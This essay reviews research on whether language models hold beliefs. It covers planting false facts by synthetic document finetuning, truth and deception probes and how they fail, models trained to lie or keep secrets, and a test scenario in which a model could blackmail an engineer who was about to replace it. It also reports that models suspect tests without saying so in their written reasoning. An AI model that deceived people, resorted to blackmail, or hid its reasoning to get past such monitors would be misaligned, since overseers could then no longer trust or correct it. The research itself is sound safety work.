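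One of their 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They compared three ways of inserting the fact: stating it persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit (a newer method than ROME), and *synthetic document finetuning*, in which another model writes tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, and the researchers train Llama on them.

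AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often inserting one aspect of a fact without the rest. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Slocum and colleagues had to split each multi-paragraph story into single-sentence edits for it. Prompting worked well on the related tasks, but the model often stopped affirming the fact when a second model argued against it. Training on documents also worked well on the related tasks, and the model usually kept affirming the fact after such arguments, and even after an instruction saying it had just been trained on something false.

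Beliefs that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text. It is unclear whether this state counts as a belief by Evans's criterion. It serves more purposes than the rat's aversion does, but it doesn't combine with the rest of what the model has learned in the way a person's belief would.

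For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. These probes classified most facts inserted by prompting or by training on documents as true. Passing this test is weak evidence that a belief is deeply held, since prompted facts also pass and the model abandons those when challenged. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to distinguish inserted falsehoods from both ordinary truths and inserted truths. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones inserted by document training, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model may still believe the falsehoods the probes caught. The documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected traces of those words.

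Training on documents requires a new model for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model to believe whatever statement appears in a special section of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted a response as showing belief if it relied on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. However, when a user challenged the answer twice, the model kept it less often than models trained on documents about that one fact.

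The inserted fact is in this model's prompt and disappears when someone removes it. The weights contain only a general tendency to treat such statements as true. So a belief can be deep, by these researchers' measure, without having its own place in the weights. The more targeted method, training a model on documents about a single false fact, damaged the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon might have expected. The shared model kept most of that ability.

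Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on several tests. They warn that this amounts to training on their own measure of belief. They also examined the model with a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the original model processed an inserted falsehood, but they hardly appeared in the trained models. This is evidence against the suspicion that the trained models silently reject the fact while going along with it. It is weaker evidence against role-play, since a novelist can describe an imaginary city without thinking "false" at every sentence.

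## Belief and the search for a lie detector

The probes that Slocum and colleagues used to test inserted facts come from an older project in AI safety, in which researchers tried to read a model's beliefs from its activations because its answers might not reveal them. A model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on people's approval may give the answers they want to hear. A method for comparing a model's beliefs with its answers would work as a lie detector.

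### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera would show under a possible plan. The AI carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. The predictor can forecast that video only by taking the tampering into account, so in some sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train the system to report such facts.

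An obvious approach is to add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers for simple scenes and hope that the reporter's answers stay truthful in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's state into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would answer. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, but differ about the hidden theft. If people sometimes label a scene wrongly, training favours the simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

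The imaginary network SmartCredit had the same ambiguity, since it might represent either creditworthiness or an assessor's verdict. Christiano and colleagues hoped to avoid difficult questions about minds by asking only about things like cameras and diamonds, which they said were not "philosophically fraught". The questions put to the reporter may be simple, but checking its answers requires knowing which of the predictor's internal states is its view of where the diamond is.

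### Looking for consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without using human answers. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and expected few other properties inside a model to follow this rule.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. It records the model's activations for both, x⁺ and x⁻. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every x⁺ and the average "No" activations from every x⁻, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the last word. A linear probe turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, and training makes the following loss as small as possible over all the questions:

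(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by answering 0.5 every time. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss is zero only when the probe gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the other.

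CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

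The second result seems to show that the model contained more accurate information than its answers reflected, although the unusual prompt may simply have disrupted those answers. Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had much the same effect. They did not test CCS on models that were lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

### Anything that flips under negation

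The loss does not depend on which answers are true. Suppose a probe gives 1 to an answer Alice agrees with and 0 to one she rejects. If Alice has an opinion about every question, each pair gets a 1 and a 0, so the loss is zero even if she is always wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this in general. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way, for instance by tossing a coin. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0. A probe that tracks truth therefore cannot have a lower loss than one that tracks the coin tosses. The theorem leaves open whether a linear probe can compute a given h from real activations, and whether training would find such a probe.

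To see what training finds, researchers asked Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, depending on their random starting values, sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair the method, subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is the difference in wording. The probe then finds the next most prominent difference, which may not be truth.

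When Farquhar and colleagues randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. The prompt gave her opinion unusual importance by describing her as an expert whose answers everybody copies. In a subtler version, the prompt explained only Alice's general attitude to companies, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies. These probes resemble the human simulator, since they predict what somebody thinks the answer is rather than the answer itself. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

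### The trouble with "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained their probes on labelled statements. They argued that a model has to keep track of truth to predict text well. For example, a writer who has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, whereas one who has written "The Earth orbits the sun" may go on to discuss the other planets.

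Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and trained a small neural network to tell the true ones from the false ones using a language model's activations. Each test used a topic left out of the training, and the network was right 71% of the time on one language model and 83% on another. They described this as extracting the language model's "internal belief".

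Two philosophers tested both methods. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, using code and data that Azaria and Mitchell had shared with them. The original sentences contained hardly any negations, so they wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The results for scientific facts, in percent correct, were:

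| Layer | Original sentences | Negated, none in training | Negated, some in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

Guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" entirely would score about 18%, because most of its right answers about the original sentences would be wrong for the negated ones. These probes therefore seem to have partly ignored it. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, along with the original versions of the scientific facts. The probes still did little better than guessing.

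CCS also failed on this model. It reached a very low loss but was right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the fourth layer from the end, the probe's output averaged 0.990 for ordinary sentences and 0.012 for negated ones. It had learned to detect negation, even though subtracting the averages should have prevented this. The failure was partly predictable, because CCS had reached only about 62% accuracy on GPT-J, the one model of this general design that Burns and colleagues tried.

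Levinstein and Herrmann expected more varied training data to produce better probes. Their deeper objection was that researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones among these also share many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe could track one of these properties instead of truth and still pass every test, because the difference would appear only on statements that nobody can label. Those are the statements for which a lie detector is needed.

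They extended this argument to CCS with the example of a statement being "true and commonly believed". A probe for that property does as well as a probe for truth only if every truth in the data is commonly believed. If few people believe some truth, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so the probe would give 0 to both, for a loss of 1. Alice's opinion is a better example, because a probe for it would give opposite answers to a statement and its negation whether or not she is right.

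Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that information about truth is not enough for a belief. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong. You can forecast prices well by reversing his tips, but he doesn't believe your forecasts and keeps buying shares based on his own. Similarly, a probe could turn a model's activations into accurate verdicts that play no part in what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that information counts as a belief only if it meets Harding's condition that the system uses it.

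### How the criticism changed an experiment

The citations to Levinstein and Herrmann in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) show what the two philosophers changed. Marks and Tegmark report in their introduction that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not". They say they are "following" Levinstein and Herrmann in adding negated statements and statements joined by "and" or "or" to their datasets. Among the limitations, they concede that they cannot distinguish whether a statement is true from whether it is commonly believed or verifiable, and they cite the two philosophers again.

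Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses what the probe finds, as the philosophers had demanded. Williams and colleagues credit the philosophers' criticism with both these causal tests and the new datasets. The citations support the claim about the datasets better. For the causal tests, Marks and Tegmark cite earlier interpretability experiments, so they might have run the tests without the criticism.

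The new datasets contained simple sentences built from templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and some datasets had a negated version. The negated sentences also helped test whether a truth probe was only detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and likelihood was 0.85 for ordinary sentences about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word.

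They found truth directions by subtracting the average activations on false statements from the average on true ones: **θ** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻. On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on statements comparing numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Training on statements together with their opposites generally helped probes work on new kinds of statement.

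For the causal test, they gave the model two Spanish translations already labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one for it to label. They added **θ** to the activations on false statements, or subtracted it on true ones, and measured how far the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE moved. Suppose this preference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that adding **θ** raises the second figure to 0.42. The intervention has then covered 1.02 of a gap of 1.2, an effect of 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labels real truths. On LLaMA-2-13B, the effects were:

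| Data used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Ordinary linear probe | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

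The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but one found directions with far more influence on the model. This supports the philosophers' claim that a probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

The last row of the table complicates the result, because a direction found in text without any facts also had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations also tend to be likely text, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and likelihood. They could have tested this by intervening on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89. If the direction for likely text then had the opposite effect while the truth direction worked as before, that would show that the two directions are different.

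### Four standards applied to one probe

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) later set out conditions for counting a state inside a model as a belief. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not want them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a state that meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat the state as a belief. Azaria and Mitchell had relied on accuracy alone, and Burns and colleagues on a form of coherence.

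We can apply the standards to the direction that Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2-13B by averaging over cities and their negations.

**Accuracy** means that the probe is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds, and a state that was usually wrong could not do that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this standard to Davidson's principle of charity, the idea that someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The direction does well on this standard, but only for simple facts. The same method and data worked poorly on the 70B model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

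**Coherence** means that a probe's probabilities fit together logically. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", it should give the two sentences joined by "and" between 0.7 and 0.8. Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes classify joined sentences accurately, but not whether the probabilities are coherent. CCS does badly on coherence even when it classifies statements correctly. Giving 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation produces a loss of 0.16, while giving 0.99 and 0.01 produces a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is.

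**Uniformity** means that one way of reading the state works for every topic. The evidence is mixed. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements that one number is larger than another separated along one direction, while true and false statements that one is smaller separated along the opposite direction. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement shared a direction. At one layer of the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements were roughly perpendicular, though they lined up in later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model could track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single state to read them from.

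**Use** means that the state guides what the model does, as a belief would. The interventions provide good evidence of this for one task, labelling statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which the model recommends an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone about to go out in the rain. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. Such tests are generally hard to design because the effect of a belief depends on the system's goals, and true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker.

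By these standards, the direction is belief-like for simple facts and one narrow task. Whether language models have beliefs or any other attitudes depends on more than this one direction.

### What a lie requires

Williams and colleagues summarise the standard philosophical definitions. To *deceive* someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, and to *lie* is to assert something false that one does not believe. A footballer who feints deceives without lying, and so does someone who leaves out an important fact. A novelist, an actor or a person who is mistaken can say false things without doing either.

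These definitions require beliefs, intentions and the ability to make assertions, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any of them. One response is to weaken the definitions and say that a model deceives if its answers regularly mislead people, whatever goes on inside it. This makes deception much easier to measure, but as Williams and colleagues point out, it removes the reason for looking inside the model. An interpretability method for detecting deception makes sense only if deception depends partly on internal states. The alternative is to look for states that work like beliefs and intentions. Truth probes are an attempt to find belief-like states, and a lie detector built on them leaves out intention.

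In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether this omission matters and found that some open models reliably deceive by making misleading statements that are not false. If a used car's engine failed the day after its last inspection, and a model asked about the car's problems replies only that the car passed that inspection, the reply is misleading but contains no false statement for a truth probe to detect.

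Experimenters usually adopt a working definition that falls between these two options. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for beliefs in answers that stay consistent across related questions, and reports that larger models are more consistent. It cites Meng and colleagues' work as evidence that models use a fact consistently across prompts, although later tests with synonyms and reversed sentences showed that this consistency can be limited. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does not try to detect deceptive intent, only "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false. It judges what the model believes from evidence such as a tool's output earlier in the same conversation. If that output shows that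 a test failed and the model then reports that it passed, it is reasonable to say that the model had the correct information.

These definitions make experiments possible, but researchers who use them infer belief from what the model says or has been shown. A model that gave the same false answer everywhere would count as believing it, and a model that overlooked the tool's output would count as lying.

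### Deception probes and trained liars

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes to detect deception directly in Llama 3.3 70B. They used pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including ones where the model concealed insider trading from its employer or deliberately did badly on a test. The chance that a deceptive response scored higher than an honest one was between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

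They still considered this too weak for a dependable defence. One problem is the number of false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 responses, a probe that catches 95% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 95 deceptive responses and about 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

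Role-play causes a different problem, because a model can write as someone with very different beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tried failed to flag the false statements. The failures were worst when the correct and incorrect answers both came from the same character. If only the false answers come from a character, a probe can succeed by detecting the role-play.

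On the standard definition, an actor's false lines are not lies, so a lie detector that doesn't flag them isn't necessarily wrong. But a probe that tracks a character's beliefs is not detecting the model's own beliefs, just as Farquhar's probes detected Alice's opinion instead. Von Klinski and colleagues want training data in which truth is not correlated with such confounding properties, much as Levinstein and Herrmann had asked for data that included negations.

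*Telling FIBS* is more optimistic. It reports that probes for knowingly false statements can detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model does not mention in its written reasoning. This suggests that probing for a narrower target helps, at least when the conversation shows what the model had reason to believe.

The hardest test so far uses models that researchers have trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) first compared four detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. Two detectors were probes on activations, one used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. All four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to say one thing while believing another. The two probes and the probability method did much worse, but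 the judge remained strong, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest answers count equally.

The judge had an advantage, however. Cooney had checked the trained models' written reasoning for signs of the hidden belief, to make sure that they believed the opposite of what they said. That check favours models whose beliefs appear in their reasoning, where the judge can read them. A model that also kept its belief out of its reasoning would be a better test of the probes, but the experimenter would then need another way to establish what it believed.

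## The intentional stance and the plan to log a model's thoughts

Truth probes rest on the assumption that beliefs are internal states researchers can find. Daniel Dennett thought instead that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer is a good way to predict what it does. If he was right, anyone who talked to a chatbot for long enough could work out what it believes, and researchers would need another reason to search its activations.

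### Dennett's three stances

From 1971, Dennett described three strategies for predicting a system. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the *physical stance* and calculate its next move from the state of its circuits. They could take the *design stance*, assume the computer works as its programmers intended, and predict the move from the program. Or they could take the *intentional stance*, assume the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expect it to play the best move it can find. This prediction sometimes fails if the program is weak, but it takes seconds, whereas nobody could finish the physical calculation during a game.

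Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the objection that thermometers would then have beliefs. Dennett answers that the intentional stance has to explain the system better than the other two stances do, and nobody understands a thermometer better by supposing that it believes the room is warm.

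Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply Dennett's view to a simulated village whose characters run on a language model and keep their memories and goals as written sentences. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met everyone in the village, invited them and asked what they would like to do at the party. An observer who didn't attribute that goal to the character would struggle to explain why it had these conversations.

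In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett used the Game of Life to answer critics who suspected that he had turned beliefs into useful fictions. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Five "on" cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One can therefore predict that a glider will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps if nothing gets in its way, without applying the rule to every cell 400 times. The rule doesn't mention gliders, but anyone who ignores them has to do far more work to make the same prediction. Dennett thought beliefs are real patterns of this kind in behaviour.

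### Interpreting Karl

In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker while knowing nothing beforehand about the speaker's language or beliefs. He called this *radical interpretation*. It is difficult because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. If a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", he may have mistaken it for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" to mean a ketch. The interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together, from many remarks, on the charitable assumption that the speaker is mostly right. The interpreter observes only behaviour, and Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes.

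In 1974 David Lewis imagined an interpreter with more information, who had all the useful physical facts about a man called Karl. He stated the problem as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." "The rest" is what Karl believes, desires and means. Each line of the solution would state that Karl believes or desires something, to some degree, at some time.

Lewis did not think this task was practical, since nobody knows enough about a human brain. Chalmers points out that it is more realistic for a neural network, because researchers can record every activation and see what the network would do under other conditions.

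### Why look inside?

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, the philosopher Alex Grzankowski (2024) argues that Lewis's extra facts matter, though they would seem unnecessary if having beliefs only required being predictable in the right way. Grzankowski criticises researchers at Microsoft who gave GPT-4 adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people and animals, and concluded from its answers that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, psychologists can infer that the child is thinking much as an adult would, partly because they know that children's brains resemble adults' brains, but they have no such evidence about a language model.

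Grzankowski also uses a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a computer that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and answers each remark by looking up a reply. It could pass any test based on conversation, but few people would call it intelligent.

A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build this machine. If each remark allowed only 20 sensible replies, a conversation of 40 remarks could go in 20⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁵² ways, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real system that converses well must produce its replies without storing every possible conversation. Good conversation is therefore some evidence about a system's internal workings, though it doesn't reveal what they are.

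Grzankowski thinks that a system is intelligent only if the meanings of its internal symbols affect how it processes them. It is hard to see how they could. Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The note would have shattered the glass whatever the word she was singing meant.

Dretske's solution relies on learning. Suppose one of an animal's brain states is usually active when fruit is overhead. If reaching up in that state brings food, learning strengthens the link between the state and the movement. The state then causes the movement because it indicates fruit. Training could link a network's states to its outputs in the same way, and Grzankowski argues that researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has.

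Someone who accepts Dennett's theory also has a reason to look inside a model. The theory concerns how a system would behave in many circumstances, most of which nobody will observe. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, finding that suspicion in its activations would help predict how it will behave when it isn't being tested. Dennett would treat this finding as evidence about a pattern in behaviour, while Grzankowski holds that the internal process is part of what makes a system intelligent.

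### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers sides with Lewis. He proposes that interpretability researchers aim, in the long term, to find out a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, as well as which concepts are active in it. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, because a model that represents people from some group being refused loans may believe that this often happens or have it as a goal.

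Many philosophers would deny that a language model believes or wants anything. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat has them if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. The term also covers maps and other representations that aren't like sentences but can be right or wrong. This definition makes the project easier to start, but a successful log of such attitudes would not show that the model has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

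Chalmers's main proposal is *thought logging*, which means building a system that records another system's attitudes over time. His example is a chess program, whose log might contain these entries:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win the game |
| Judgement, with probability 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Moves the queen to f8 |

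A complete log would be impossible, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, the most important ones, or those that match a query. A better log would also link each entry to the earlier ones that led to it, so a reader could see the program's reasons.

None of the methods available when Chalmers was writing could produce such a log, but he thought that each could contribute something:

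| Method | Possible contribution to a log | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Finds activity that supports a chosen fact | Handles one fact at a time, and no goals or probabilities |
| Probes | Test whether a model represents a chosen proposition as true | Need correct answers for training, and don't obviously extend to goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | List active features that nobody chose in advance | Mostly find concepts, not how these combine into propositions |
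| A model's written reasoning | Is already in sentences, and may state goals and probabilities | Often misdescribes the internal process and leaves much out |

### Propositional probes

Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) addressed the problem of combining concepts. Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in France. One probe finds the names in the activations and another finds the countries, but the resulting list doesn't show who lives where. Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised the same problem for sets of features that don't show who loves whom. A third probe compares the activations within the "binding subspace", where the vectors for a person and that person's country share values. The method can then output LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

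Building propositions from parts saves a lot of work. Ten names and ten countries give 100 possible propositions about who lives where, just as Evans's ten names and ten predicates gave 100 sentences. An ordinary approach would need a separate probe for each proposition.

Chalmers calls the method suggestive but far from open-ended, because researchers have to choose in advance which kinds of things and relations to look for. It also detects only what the model represents as true in a small, artificial world. A thought log would have to distinguish a belief that Greg lives in Italy from a plan to send him there.

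### Asking questions about activations

Later tools use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about the activations of another copy of the same model. A researcher writes a prompt containing a placeholder, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The method then rescales the activation under study, **v**, to the length of the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, **h**, and adds the two, giving **h** + ‖**h**‖**v**/‖**v**‖. The rescaling keeps **v** from being too weak to have an effect or so strong that it overwhelms everything else.

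Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, in which the oracles answered questions about instructions the other model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, or predicted the words before or after the ones whose activations they were given. The researchers then tested the oracles on models they had never encountered, which had been trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other models followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59% on these, compared with 52% for the best such method.

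The best behavioural method was simply to have the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat it on two of the three secret-keeping tests and did worse on the third.

An oracle could also score well by reconstructing the text that the model was reading and answering from that, without learning anything else about the model's state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues raised this concern in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) and devised a test for it. Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for Maria's favourite food, which was in the model's weights but not in the text.

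The oracles were right about 14% of the time on openly available models and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. Without oracle training, the openly available models were right 5% of the time. The oracles evidently do more than reconstruct the text, though not reliably. Some of their errors may come from the models they were reading, which answered over 80% of direct questions about the biographies correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions were asked in yes-or-no form.

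Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little information, because nobody trained them to express doubt. A team at Anthropic trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about ten percentage points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers as partial remedies, but describes text reconstruction as a remaining obstacle to evaluating oracles.

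### Turning activations into English and back

The Anthropic team's main tool describes activations without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together. A *verbaliser* turns an activation **h** into a few short paragraphs of English, and a *reconstructor* turns the paragraphs back into an activation **ĥ**. Training reduces the average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖². The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with English in place of the dictionary.

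The team measured success with R², as Gurnee and Tegmark had done for their map of places. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation. Since the training objective doesn't require the text to make sense, the two networks could have developed a private code. The team made this less likely by first training both networks on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 suggested what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the networks apparently weren't relying on hidden signals in the wording.

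The explanations led to some discoveries that the team could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The team then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.

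They also tested explanations by editing them. Claude was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This could have happened just because the edit contained the word "mouse".

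A second experiment rules out this possibility. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit changed only the description of the reward, so the explanation seems to have captured something that influenced the choice. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the setup.

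### Does Claude think it is being tested?

The team's most important use of the tool concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In one test, Claude learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and it could blackmail him. In one run it declined, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

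Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen points in each conversation and counted the conversation as showing awareness of a test if the explanation at any of those points suggested one. More than 5% of conversations met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions used for comparison, two met the criterion, and both were about designing evaluations.

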